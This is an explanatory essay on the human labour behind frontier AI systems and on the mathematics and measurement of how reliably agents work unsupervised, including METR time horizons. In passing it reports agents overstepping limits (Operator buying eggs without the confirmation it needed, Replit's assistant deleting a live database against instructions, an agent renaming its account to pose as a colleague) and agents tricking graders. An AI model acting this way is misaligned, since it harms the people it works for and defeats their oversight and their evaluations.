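# How much human input frontier AI systems still need, and the human labour behind them

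## Where people enter the making and running of an AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 such models write software, prepare reports and search the web. Companies increasingly run them as agents, giving them tools such as a browser or a code runner so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. People disagree about how much human work this still takes. The companies that sell the models, and many of their customers, report that an agent can now work for hours or days with little oversight. Critics say the systems depend on a large amount of human labour that users never see. They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, from reliability, which covers how consistently it does what people want, how well it copes with changed conditions, how predictably it fails and how little harm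 its failures do.

People disagree about how much human input AI systems still need partly because they count different things. In the broadest sense, human input is any human work that an AI system needs. It enters at many points, from the training text to the answer a user receives.

### From raw text to a trained model

The first people to contribute to an AI system are the writers of the text it learns from. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model learns by predicting what comes next in that text. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone, a token being a word or a piece of one. Anthropic took the text from web pages, code repositories, licensed collections, private datasets and physical texts that it acquired,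 and added synthetic text from other models. Most of the writers were not writing for a model, and nobody recorded their hours, so any count of labour has to start later, with the people whom a company pays or asks to produce training material.

Some of those people are users. Anthropic also trains on chats and coding sessions from customers who allow it, on the feedback they send with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and on data from its employees' use of unreleased versions. A programmer who corrects Claude while fixing a piece of software may therefore also be supplying a training example for the next model.

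Post-training follows pretraining and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, the safety and performance document for the release, contains little about how people took part in that phase. An earlier paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes the basic method, which OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps.

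First, contractors wrote demonstrations of how a good assistant would answer a prompt, and GPT-3 learned to imitate about 13,000 of them. Contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because few customers were initially sending GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions.

Next, contractors compared. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one sitting with nine answers produces 36 comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give every answer a score $r$, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

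$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The last step needed no new human labels. The assistant answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the assistant towards the ones that scored well. Training a model using scores for its own attempts is called reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores are based on people's preferences. This method lets one person's judgement stand in for many that nobody has to make, which matters when estimating how much labour lies behind a single answer.

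Since then, people have also begun building training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a grader scores it. Aakash Sabharwal of Scale AI, a company that sells training data, likens the ones it builds to "flight simulators for AI" in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*. For some tasks the grader is a program that computes the score, for instance by running tests on code, which makes the reward "verifiable". Where no single right answer exists, an expert usually writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, another training company, told Fast Company Middle East that she asks the model questions that might have stumped her in practice, looks for the point where it fails, and then writes the response it should have given.

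All of this, from demonstrations to rubrics, is training labour. A data worker is a person a company pays to produce, label or grade such material for training or testing.

People also help test the models, though their involvement varies between releases. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, but does not say how many there are or how many hours they work. To assess whether Opus 5 might help someone make biological weapons, it ran only automated tests, on the ground that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was still stronger in that field. Even these tests depended on human work, since one of them compares the model's results with those of 57 human specialists. For a later and stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used human testers again. Panels of experts and non-experts probed the model, and five PhD-level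 biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise defences against engineered pathogens. Independent experts then graded the results. The human share of testing therefore followed the perceived danger of the model, and looking at Opus 5 alone would have suggested a decline that the next release reversed.

### From a trained model to a working service

Once a model is in use, people instruct it, approve its steps, correct it and check what it produces. This is supervision, and each time someone stops, corrects or redirects a system at work is an intervention. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the Japanese internet company Rakuten, describes how supervision used to work there. Yusuke Kaji, who runs AI for business at the company, had to break work into well-defined chunks before handing it over. On a job of five hours or more,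 one wrong assumption at the start could waste the entire run, and only a person checking on the work could catch it.

Operating labour is the work a provider's own staff or contractors do to keep a service running, such as answering when the software is stuck or deciding whether a flagged picture should come down. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) illustrate it with an imagined scene, based on workers they had met, about Uber's identity check. A driver shaves off his beard, his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, and the software suspends his account. A worker in Hyderabad, on a platform called CrowdFlower, compares the two photographs within a time limit and confirms that they show the same man. The driver and his passenger notice nothing. Gray and Suri put the number of such human checks at about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000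 a day.

### Two claims about where the work went

People who say that models need less supervision mean that users can build fewer supporting tools, write less detailed instructions and check less of the work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model "needs less scaffolding". The model finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, where earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools built to help them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces guidance that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for the new one. Kaji says in Anthropic's account that Fable 5 catches its own errors in the small hours without waiting for him to report them, so he can sleep through the night. By November 2026 Anthropic was advertising, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model that works on ambiguous problems for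 days, verifies its own work and can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

These descriptions come from a seller and a customer it chose, and they include no count of interventions before and after. Both report that a person now gives fewer instructions and checks on the work less often during a single job.

The opposing claim, which is about the whole system, comes from Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist. They use "ghost work" for the opaque employment behind apps, websites and AI systems. Companies often hide this work on purpose. Gray and Suri distinguish people who step in when the software fails from people who teach it, and argue that both groups will still be needed. Their "paradox of automation's last mile" is that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". In their account, engineers find a task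 that software cannot do, hire people to do it, and train the software on the results. The software improves and the people move on, but by then someone has thought of a more ambitious use for AI, which again requires people to do what the software cannot.

Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* describes AI's development so far as built on exploiting workers and users, whereas Gray and Suri call on-demand work "neither inherently good nor bad" and blame how companies organise and conceal it.

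Gray and Suri had more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses, gathered over five years on four platforms in the United States and India. This is good evidence that the labour existed and of how it worked, but it cannot justify the word "always", which is a forecast. Some of the gaps they describe, such as telling sarcasm from hate speech, belonged to the filtering software of the 2010s. Their mechanism also implies that human input to any fixed task falls once the software has learned it. They deny that the total falls, since the list of tasks keeps growing.

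### From ImageNet to paid experts

The modern history of this labour begins with pictures. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues started in the late 2000s, needed people because search engines were poor labellers: among mammals, as Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported, only 26% of the images downloaded for an average category showed the right animal. Li's team worked out what it would take to check them by hand. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people looking at every image and a speed of two images a second,

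$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

of unbroken looking, or around 167,000 hours. In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can offer small payments for small tasks, and divided the years among strangers. Workers saw a grid of pictures and clicked on the good ones. Some did not read the definitions, so the researchers added a quiz. From nothing in July 2008 the collection reached 11 million images by April 2010 and eventually 15 million, and Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, counted 49,000 workers from 167 countries. In the yearly contest built on the collection, software's error in classifying images fell about tenfold between 2010 and 2017.

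InstructGPT needed far fewer people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On that test, a modest amount of human judgement outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so their feedback was partly a matter of taste.

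Data workers also used to be more visible. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* thanks its contractors by name and calls their data essential, while the Opus 5 system card does not thank any data workers by name.

By late 2025 the work was going to more qualified people. Matt Fitzpatrick, who heads the training company Invisible Technologies, told Fast Company Middle East that people used to think of the industry as "commodity labeling", such as marking pictures as cat or dog, but that its pools now hold "way more PhDs". Mercor gave its average pay as more than $85 an hour. Joan, a Houston woman whom Gray and Suri interviewed, made roughly $40 in a ten-hour day, or about $4 an hour, much of it from judging flagged pictures. The jobs and years differ, but the gap gives an idea of how much pay for an hour of human work can vary. Edwin Chen of Surge AI says general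 workers are still needed because models still need steady training on basic problems. Chen and Fitzpatrick both sell human expertise, so they have a commercial interest in saying it is still in demand.

### Four measures that people confuse

When someone says that AI needs less human input, the statement could refer to any of four quantities.

Human minutes per task is the one that a user notices. Kaji's good night's sleep belongs here.

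Human minutes per task and human minutes per unit of output can move in opposite directions, because the size of a task is not fixed. Suppose a team used to split a project into ten tasks and spent six minutes supervising each. Now it hands over the whole project as one task and spends twenty minutes supervising it. Minutes per task have risen from six to twenty, while minutes per finished project have fallen from sixty to twenty.

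Total human hours add up everybody's work, wherever it happens. Take a company whose agents do 1,000 tasks a month, with two interventions in each, which makes 2,000 interventions. A better model arrives and interventions fall tenfold, to 0.2 per task. Since the agents are now so little trouble, the company gives them fifty times as many tasks:

$$50{,}000 \times 0.2 = 10{,}000$$

Total interventions have risen fivefold. At ten minutes each, supervision has fallen from 20 minutes per task to 2, but the monthly total has risen from about 333 hours to about 1,667. The total falls only if the number of tasks grows by a smaller factor than interventions per task shrink. Something similar seems to be happening at Rakuten. In Anthropic's account, the agents close issues roughly ten times faster, the number of tasks keeps rising, and human judgement has become the constraint. Kaji maintains that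 the number of tasks that truly need a person remains manageable, but without figures it is hard to say whether the growth in tasks outweighs the drop in interventions per task.

Training labour complicates the total further, since most of it comes before the first task. If $T$ is the hours spent on training, $N$ the number of tasks, and $s$ and $o$ the hours of supervision and operating labour per task, then

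$$\text{total hours} = T + N(s + o), \qquad \text{hours per task} = \frac{T}{N} + s + o$$

If people spend a million hours helping to train a system that then completes a billion tasks, their labour comes to 3.6 seconds per task. These numbers are invented but not absurd, and they show how a user who reports that people are barely involved and a labour researcher who reports a million hours of work can both be telling the truth.

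If better models leave people only the hard cases, the remaining work will need specialists, and specialists are not interchangeable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to grade the same 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement, and it was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for the grades. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Three raters in one field cannot show how experts disagree in general, but their results show that an hour of feedback from one qualified person may teach a model something different from an hour of feedback from another. Counting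 the hours of human input would not reveal this difference.

Each measure draws on different kinds of evidence. Usage records, which log when people approve, interrupt or redirect an agent, are the most direct source for minutes per task. Controlled tests show how far a model gets when nobody steps in, and case reports follow single long runs closely, though companies tend to publish the ones that went well. Measuring minutes per unit of output requires studies that time people checking and repairing AI work, then assess the finished product. Total hours are the hardest to measure. Market records show spending, which can be converted into hours only if the pay rate is known. Company disclosures cover some of the staff who run services, and interviews and surveys of data workers can reveal unpaid hours missing from both sources. Experiments that train models with less human data test whether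 training needs as many human hours as it now takes. Evidence on skill comes from job advertisements, pay rates, workers' own accounts of what the tasks demand, and studies that compare what experts and non-experts catch.

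## What reliability without a supervisor requires in theory

A person who checks an agent's work after every step can stop a mistake from affecting later steps. Without those checks, mistakes accumulate, and even a small error rate per step can cause most long tasks to fail.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing correctly is then

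$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Over 100 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time on each step finishes correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step the figure is about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps $H$ an agent can take before its chance of success drops to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

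An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. An agent with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. The second agent can therefore do jobs ten times as long, but it would score only slightly higher on a test of short questions.

Now add a verifier, which is a program, model or person that decides whether a result is correct. Say it catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and lets the agent try a rejected step once more. With 99% accuracy, a step ends up wrong if the verifier misses the error, or if it catches the error and the retry fails too:

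$$0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.00109$$

The success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to $0.99891^{100}$, or about 90%. A verifier that misses a fair share of errors therefore improves reliability about as much as a tenfold cut in the agent's own error rate.

Voting can have a similar effect without a separate verifier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a separate call to a small model and kept asking until one answer led every other by three votes. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a race to a lead of $k$ votes with probability

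$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99% and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had put the winning strategy in the prompt and defined the steps in advance, so the run tested how well models carry out a known plan. Most office work comes without a known strategy or predefined steps. Voting also works only when the model's most common answer is right. If the model usually gets a step wrong, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

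### Errors that come together

Retries and votes don't help if the new answer is wrong for the same reason as the old one. Suppose the 1% of steps that fail in the example are all steps the model cannot do at all. Retrying then repeats the mistake, and the success rate over 100 steps stays at 37% however good the verifier is. If half the errors are of this kind, the success rate is about 57%. The verifier is still useful because it turns most of the silent failures into points where the agent could stop and ask for help, but this brings back human supervision.

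Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild version of this. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Errors that the verifier shares with the agent are more dangerous, because they pass unnoticed. If the verifier in the example shares the agent's blind spots and catches only half of its errors, success drops from 90% to about 60%. Using another company's model as the verifier helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60%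 of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after accounting for whether the same company made both. A model used as a judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Those models are now old, but later work points the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) reports that ordinary language models, even when set to high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster grading model.

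A flawed verifier also puts a ceiling on what retries can achieve. If an agent's attempt is right with probability $p$, and the verifier wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of bad attempts, then retrying until something passes gives a correct result with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

On a hard problem where $p$ is 20% and $f$ is 10%, the ceiling is 71%, and more computing does not raise it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the effect on programming problems. The verifier was each problem's ordinary tests, and a much larger hidden set of tests determined which solutions really worked. Weaker models produced more code that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The ceiling does not apply to software that checks mathematical proofs,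 because it accepts no false proofs and so $f$ is zero.

### Whether agents have a half-life

Real tasks seldom divide into steps that anyone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured the length of a task by how long a person would need for it, following METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, a hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. It makes agents behave like radioactive atoms. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length $T$, then on tasks of length $t$

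$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Solving for $t$ gives a success rate of 80% on tasks of about $0.32T$ and 99% on tasks of about $T/69$. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) requires tasks about ten times shorter.

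The model assumes that a task consists of parts that must all succeed, that risk depends only on human working time, that failures are independent, and that the agent never repairs an earlier mistake. An agent that notices and fixes its errors will succeed more often than the model predicts. One whose errors make further errors more likely will succeed less often, and Sinha and colleagues found this pattern when they asked AI models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier turns, its later accuracy dropped further. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect, but models that reason before they answer were less susceptible.

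In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's results had used a curve with one more parameter, $k$, which sets how the hazard changes as a task goes on:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k$ equal to 1 this is the old model, and with $k$ below 1 the hazard falls. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gives values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, the two versions allow these task lengths:

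| Success rate wanted | Constant hazard | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 hours | 25 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

For a given 50% time horizon, a falling hazard rate implies a higher success rate on very long tasks than a constant one does, but a shorter task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-hazard curve, and Ord points out that it puts the 99% length about twenty times higher. We can therefore infer very little from a measured 50% time horizon about how long an agent can work at the reliability that much paid work needs.

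Agents may not even become safer as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show whether they do, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have 100 tasks, 50 that it never fails and 50 that it fails with a half-life of one hour. It would fail 25 of the 100 tasks in the first hour (25%) and 12 or 13 of the remaining 75 in the second (about 17%). The overall hazard would fall even though no single task became safer.

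Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of sums in which each result fed into the next. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the difference. When the second half was run as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Artificial sums and small models differ greatly from office work, but the result suggests that breaking a long job at checkpoints may help more than $p^n$ implies, provided something can confirm that the work is correct at each one.

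### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on one task can summarise the attempts in two ways. The statistic pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all $k$. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A user who can recognise a good result may care mostly about pass@5, but pass^5 matters when nobody will check the results.

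Models can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by how many tasks they complete at least once or by how many they complete every time. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on 25 banking tasks, eight times each. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus completed 17 at least once and six of those all eight times. The exact figures mean little with only 25 tasks, and they predict results over eight future attempts only if those attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same.

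A model's average success rate doesn't show how consistently it completes each task. In a larger test, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about three in 10,000 tasks all 20 times, so there must be a large group of tasks that it almost always completes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and completed 89% of tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times.

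Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can keep those tasks and hand over the rest. When it fails unpredictably at the same overall rate, somebody has to watch everything. Even in the first case, a person has to find out which tasks the agent fails.

### How many clean trials it takes

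Suppose an agent completes $n$ trials without a failure. Its true failure rate $q$ might still be above zero, since an agent with a low rate often gets through $n$ trials by luck. The chance of that is $(1-q)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred clean trials therefore support only the claim that the agent fails less than 3% of the time, which at 50,000 tasks a month could mean up to 1,500 failures. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. Someone or something also has to judge every trial correctly. At ten minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to judge 3,000 trials. If a verifier judges them instead, any kind of failure it cannot detect will not count against the agent.

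Engineers ran into the limits of this approach long before AI agents existed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 asked whether anything could shorten the wait. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, started from what an observer may believe after $t$ hours without failure. If the observer began with no view about the failure rate, the chance of another $s$ clean hours is

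$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. Having 99% confidence in the next thousand hours requires 99,000 failure-free hours first. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only if they already had strong grounds to expect the system to be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual grounds, such as good engineering practice and the record of similar products, and concluded that these help but fall far short of what the most demanding targets require.

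*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examines a popular method for reducing the testing needed, in which three teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. The three modest failure rates multiply into a tiny one only if the programs fail independently. In experiments, separately written programs had failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, and proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as the method was meant to save. The same objection applies to language models that check one another.

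Most office work can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours, and an agent that works entirely on a computer can complete thousands of trials a day. For a short task with a trustworthy automatic verifier, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million is a matter of paying for enough trials. The 1993 arguments apply most strongly to work where a failure could kill someone, where each trial takes days, or where only a person can judge the result.

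All these calculations also assume that the future resembles the trials. A new version of the model is a different system, so 3,000 clean runs of the old version count as evidence about the new one only if there is reason to think the new one is no worse. The tasks can change too. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) mentions that leading models solved about 77% of the problems in SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repairs, in February 2026, but 36% in a version that keeps adding new problems. The new problems may simply be harder, or the models may have met the older ones in training. Either way, the 77% figure was a poor guide to performance on new work. People who trust an agent also start giving it harder jobs.

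### What has to replace the supervisor

A verifier has to judge the outcome because an agent's own report of it is unreliable. Many of the failed runs that Li and colleagues recorded had ended cleanly after a series of valid actions. They caught these failures with task-specific checks that inspected the databases afterwards for missing or extra changes. Where a verifier has to work from a rubric, the verdict may depend on which expert applies the rubric, as it did with the three psychiatrists.

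An agent also needs a rule for when to stop and ask. If asking costs $A$ and a failure costs $L$, it should continue alone only while its chance of failure is below $A/L$. If a question takes \$5 of somebody's time, the limit is 1% for a \$500 mistake and 0.01% for a \$50,000 one. The rule works only if the agent accurately estimates its own chance of failure, and people have to supply the two costs. An agent can also break a rule it has been given. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of OpenAI's Operator, which was asked only to find cheap eggs but bought some for \$31.43 without the confirmation its safeguards required. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents choose correctly between continuing, diverting and stopping. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts on 54% of the tasks where it should have continued, but in no attempt on the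 18 tasks where it should have diverted.

Limiting the damage a failure can do makes all the other conditions easier to meet. Suppose a company can accept an average loss of \$1 per task. If a failure costs \$1,000, the agent must fail less than once in a thousand tasks, which takes 3,000 trials without a failure to show. If a spending cap and a delay before payments leave the account limit the loss to \$50, one failure in 50 is acceptable, and 150 trials without a failure are enough. Such limits have to be built into the agent's permissions, because an agent may not follow instructions. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

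Recovery is difficult because returning to an earlier state often fails to remove the cause of the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record held evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it does show what a recovery system would have to handle. Restoring an agent's earlier state also leaves some of its effects in place. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question renamed its own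 account "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Rolling back the agent would have left the account renamed.

People still do much of the work of meeting these conditions. They decide what counts as correct, judge how serious each kind of mistake would be, set the permissions and arrange for backups. Models can draft the checks and propose the limits, but someone has to establish that a model's draft doesn't miss the same errors as the agent. Most of this work, like training labour, serves many tasks, but some of it has to be repeated whenever the model or the conditions change.

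Answerability is the only condition that better models do not help to meet. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, a person or a company has to find out what happened, pay for it and change the system. Finding out what happened can be hard. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, a model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who originally labelled those runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

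## Controlled tests of agents left to work alone

In a controlled test, researchers give an agent a task, some tools and a limit on time or computing, then let it work without answering its questions or correcting its course. The success rate is the most direct measure available of whether models can work without supervision, at least on the kinds of task tested.

### How METR measures the length of a task

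METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires and asks to work as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.

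An agent then tries every task six times, a program grades the results, and METR fits a curve to them. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^{\beta}}$$

Here $T$ is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate, is $T \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

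A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

Testing an agent that works alone also takes a good deal of human work. After the runs, language models and keyword searches flag runs where the agent may have tricked the grader instead of doing the task. Several people then read the flagged runs and correct the scores. Testing one model takes METR at least a week or two.

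### From seconds to hours

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds. The later estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses 228 tasks, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
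| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024.

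The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. The human times are also less reliable there, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more and estimated the rest. For these reasons, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

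Errors in the estimates of human time affect the trend less than any single figure. If the estimates were twice as long as they should be, a 12-hour horizon might really be about six hours. But that error equals one doubling of the horizon, so it would shift the curve by only a few months.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR revised its task suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that success on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, is enough to predict the trend, so a company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that solutions to around a third of the HCAST tasks in the original study can be found in models' training data. Models may therefore have solved some tasks from memory, and a success rate alone cannot show how many.

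Human time may also be an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of that flat stretch lies between GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of one hour, so part of the increase between them may reflect the scale more than the models. Later increases have come in a range where, by Fithian's estimate, longer tasks are harder.

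### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes at its release, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, the ratio would be 0.32, and GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. METR soon corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the 50% estimate fell to about 12 hours. With that estimate, a ratio of 0.32 would require an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

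The constant-hazard model fails here mainly because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent. In METR's analysis of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a constant hazard, each task would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success, and six attempts would have given the same result every time on only 3% to 7% of tasks, rather than the observed two thirds or so.

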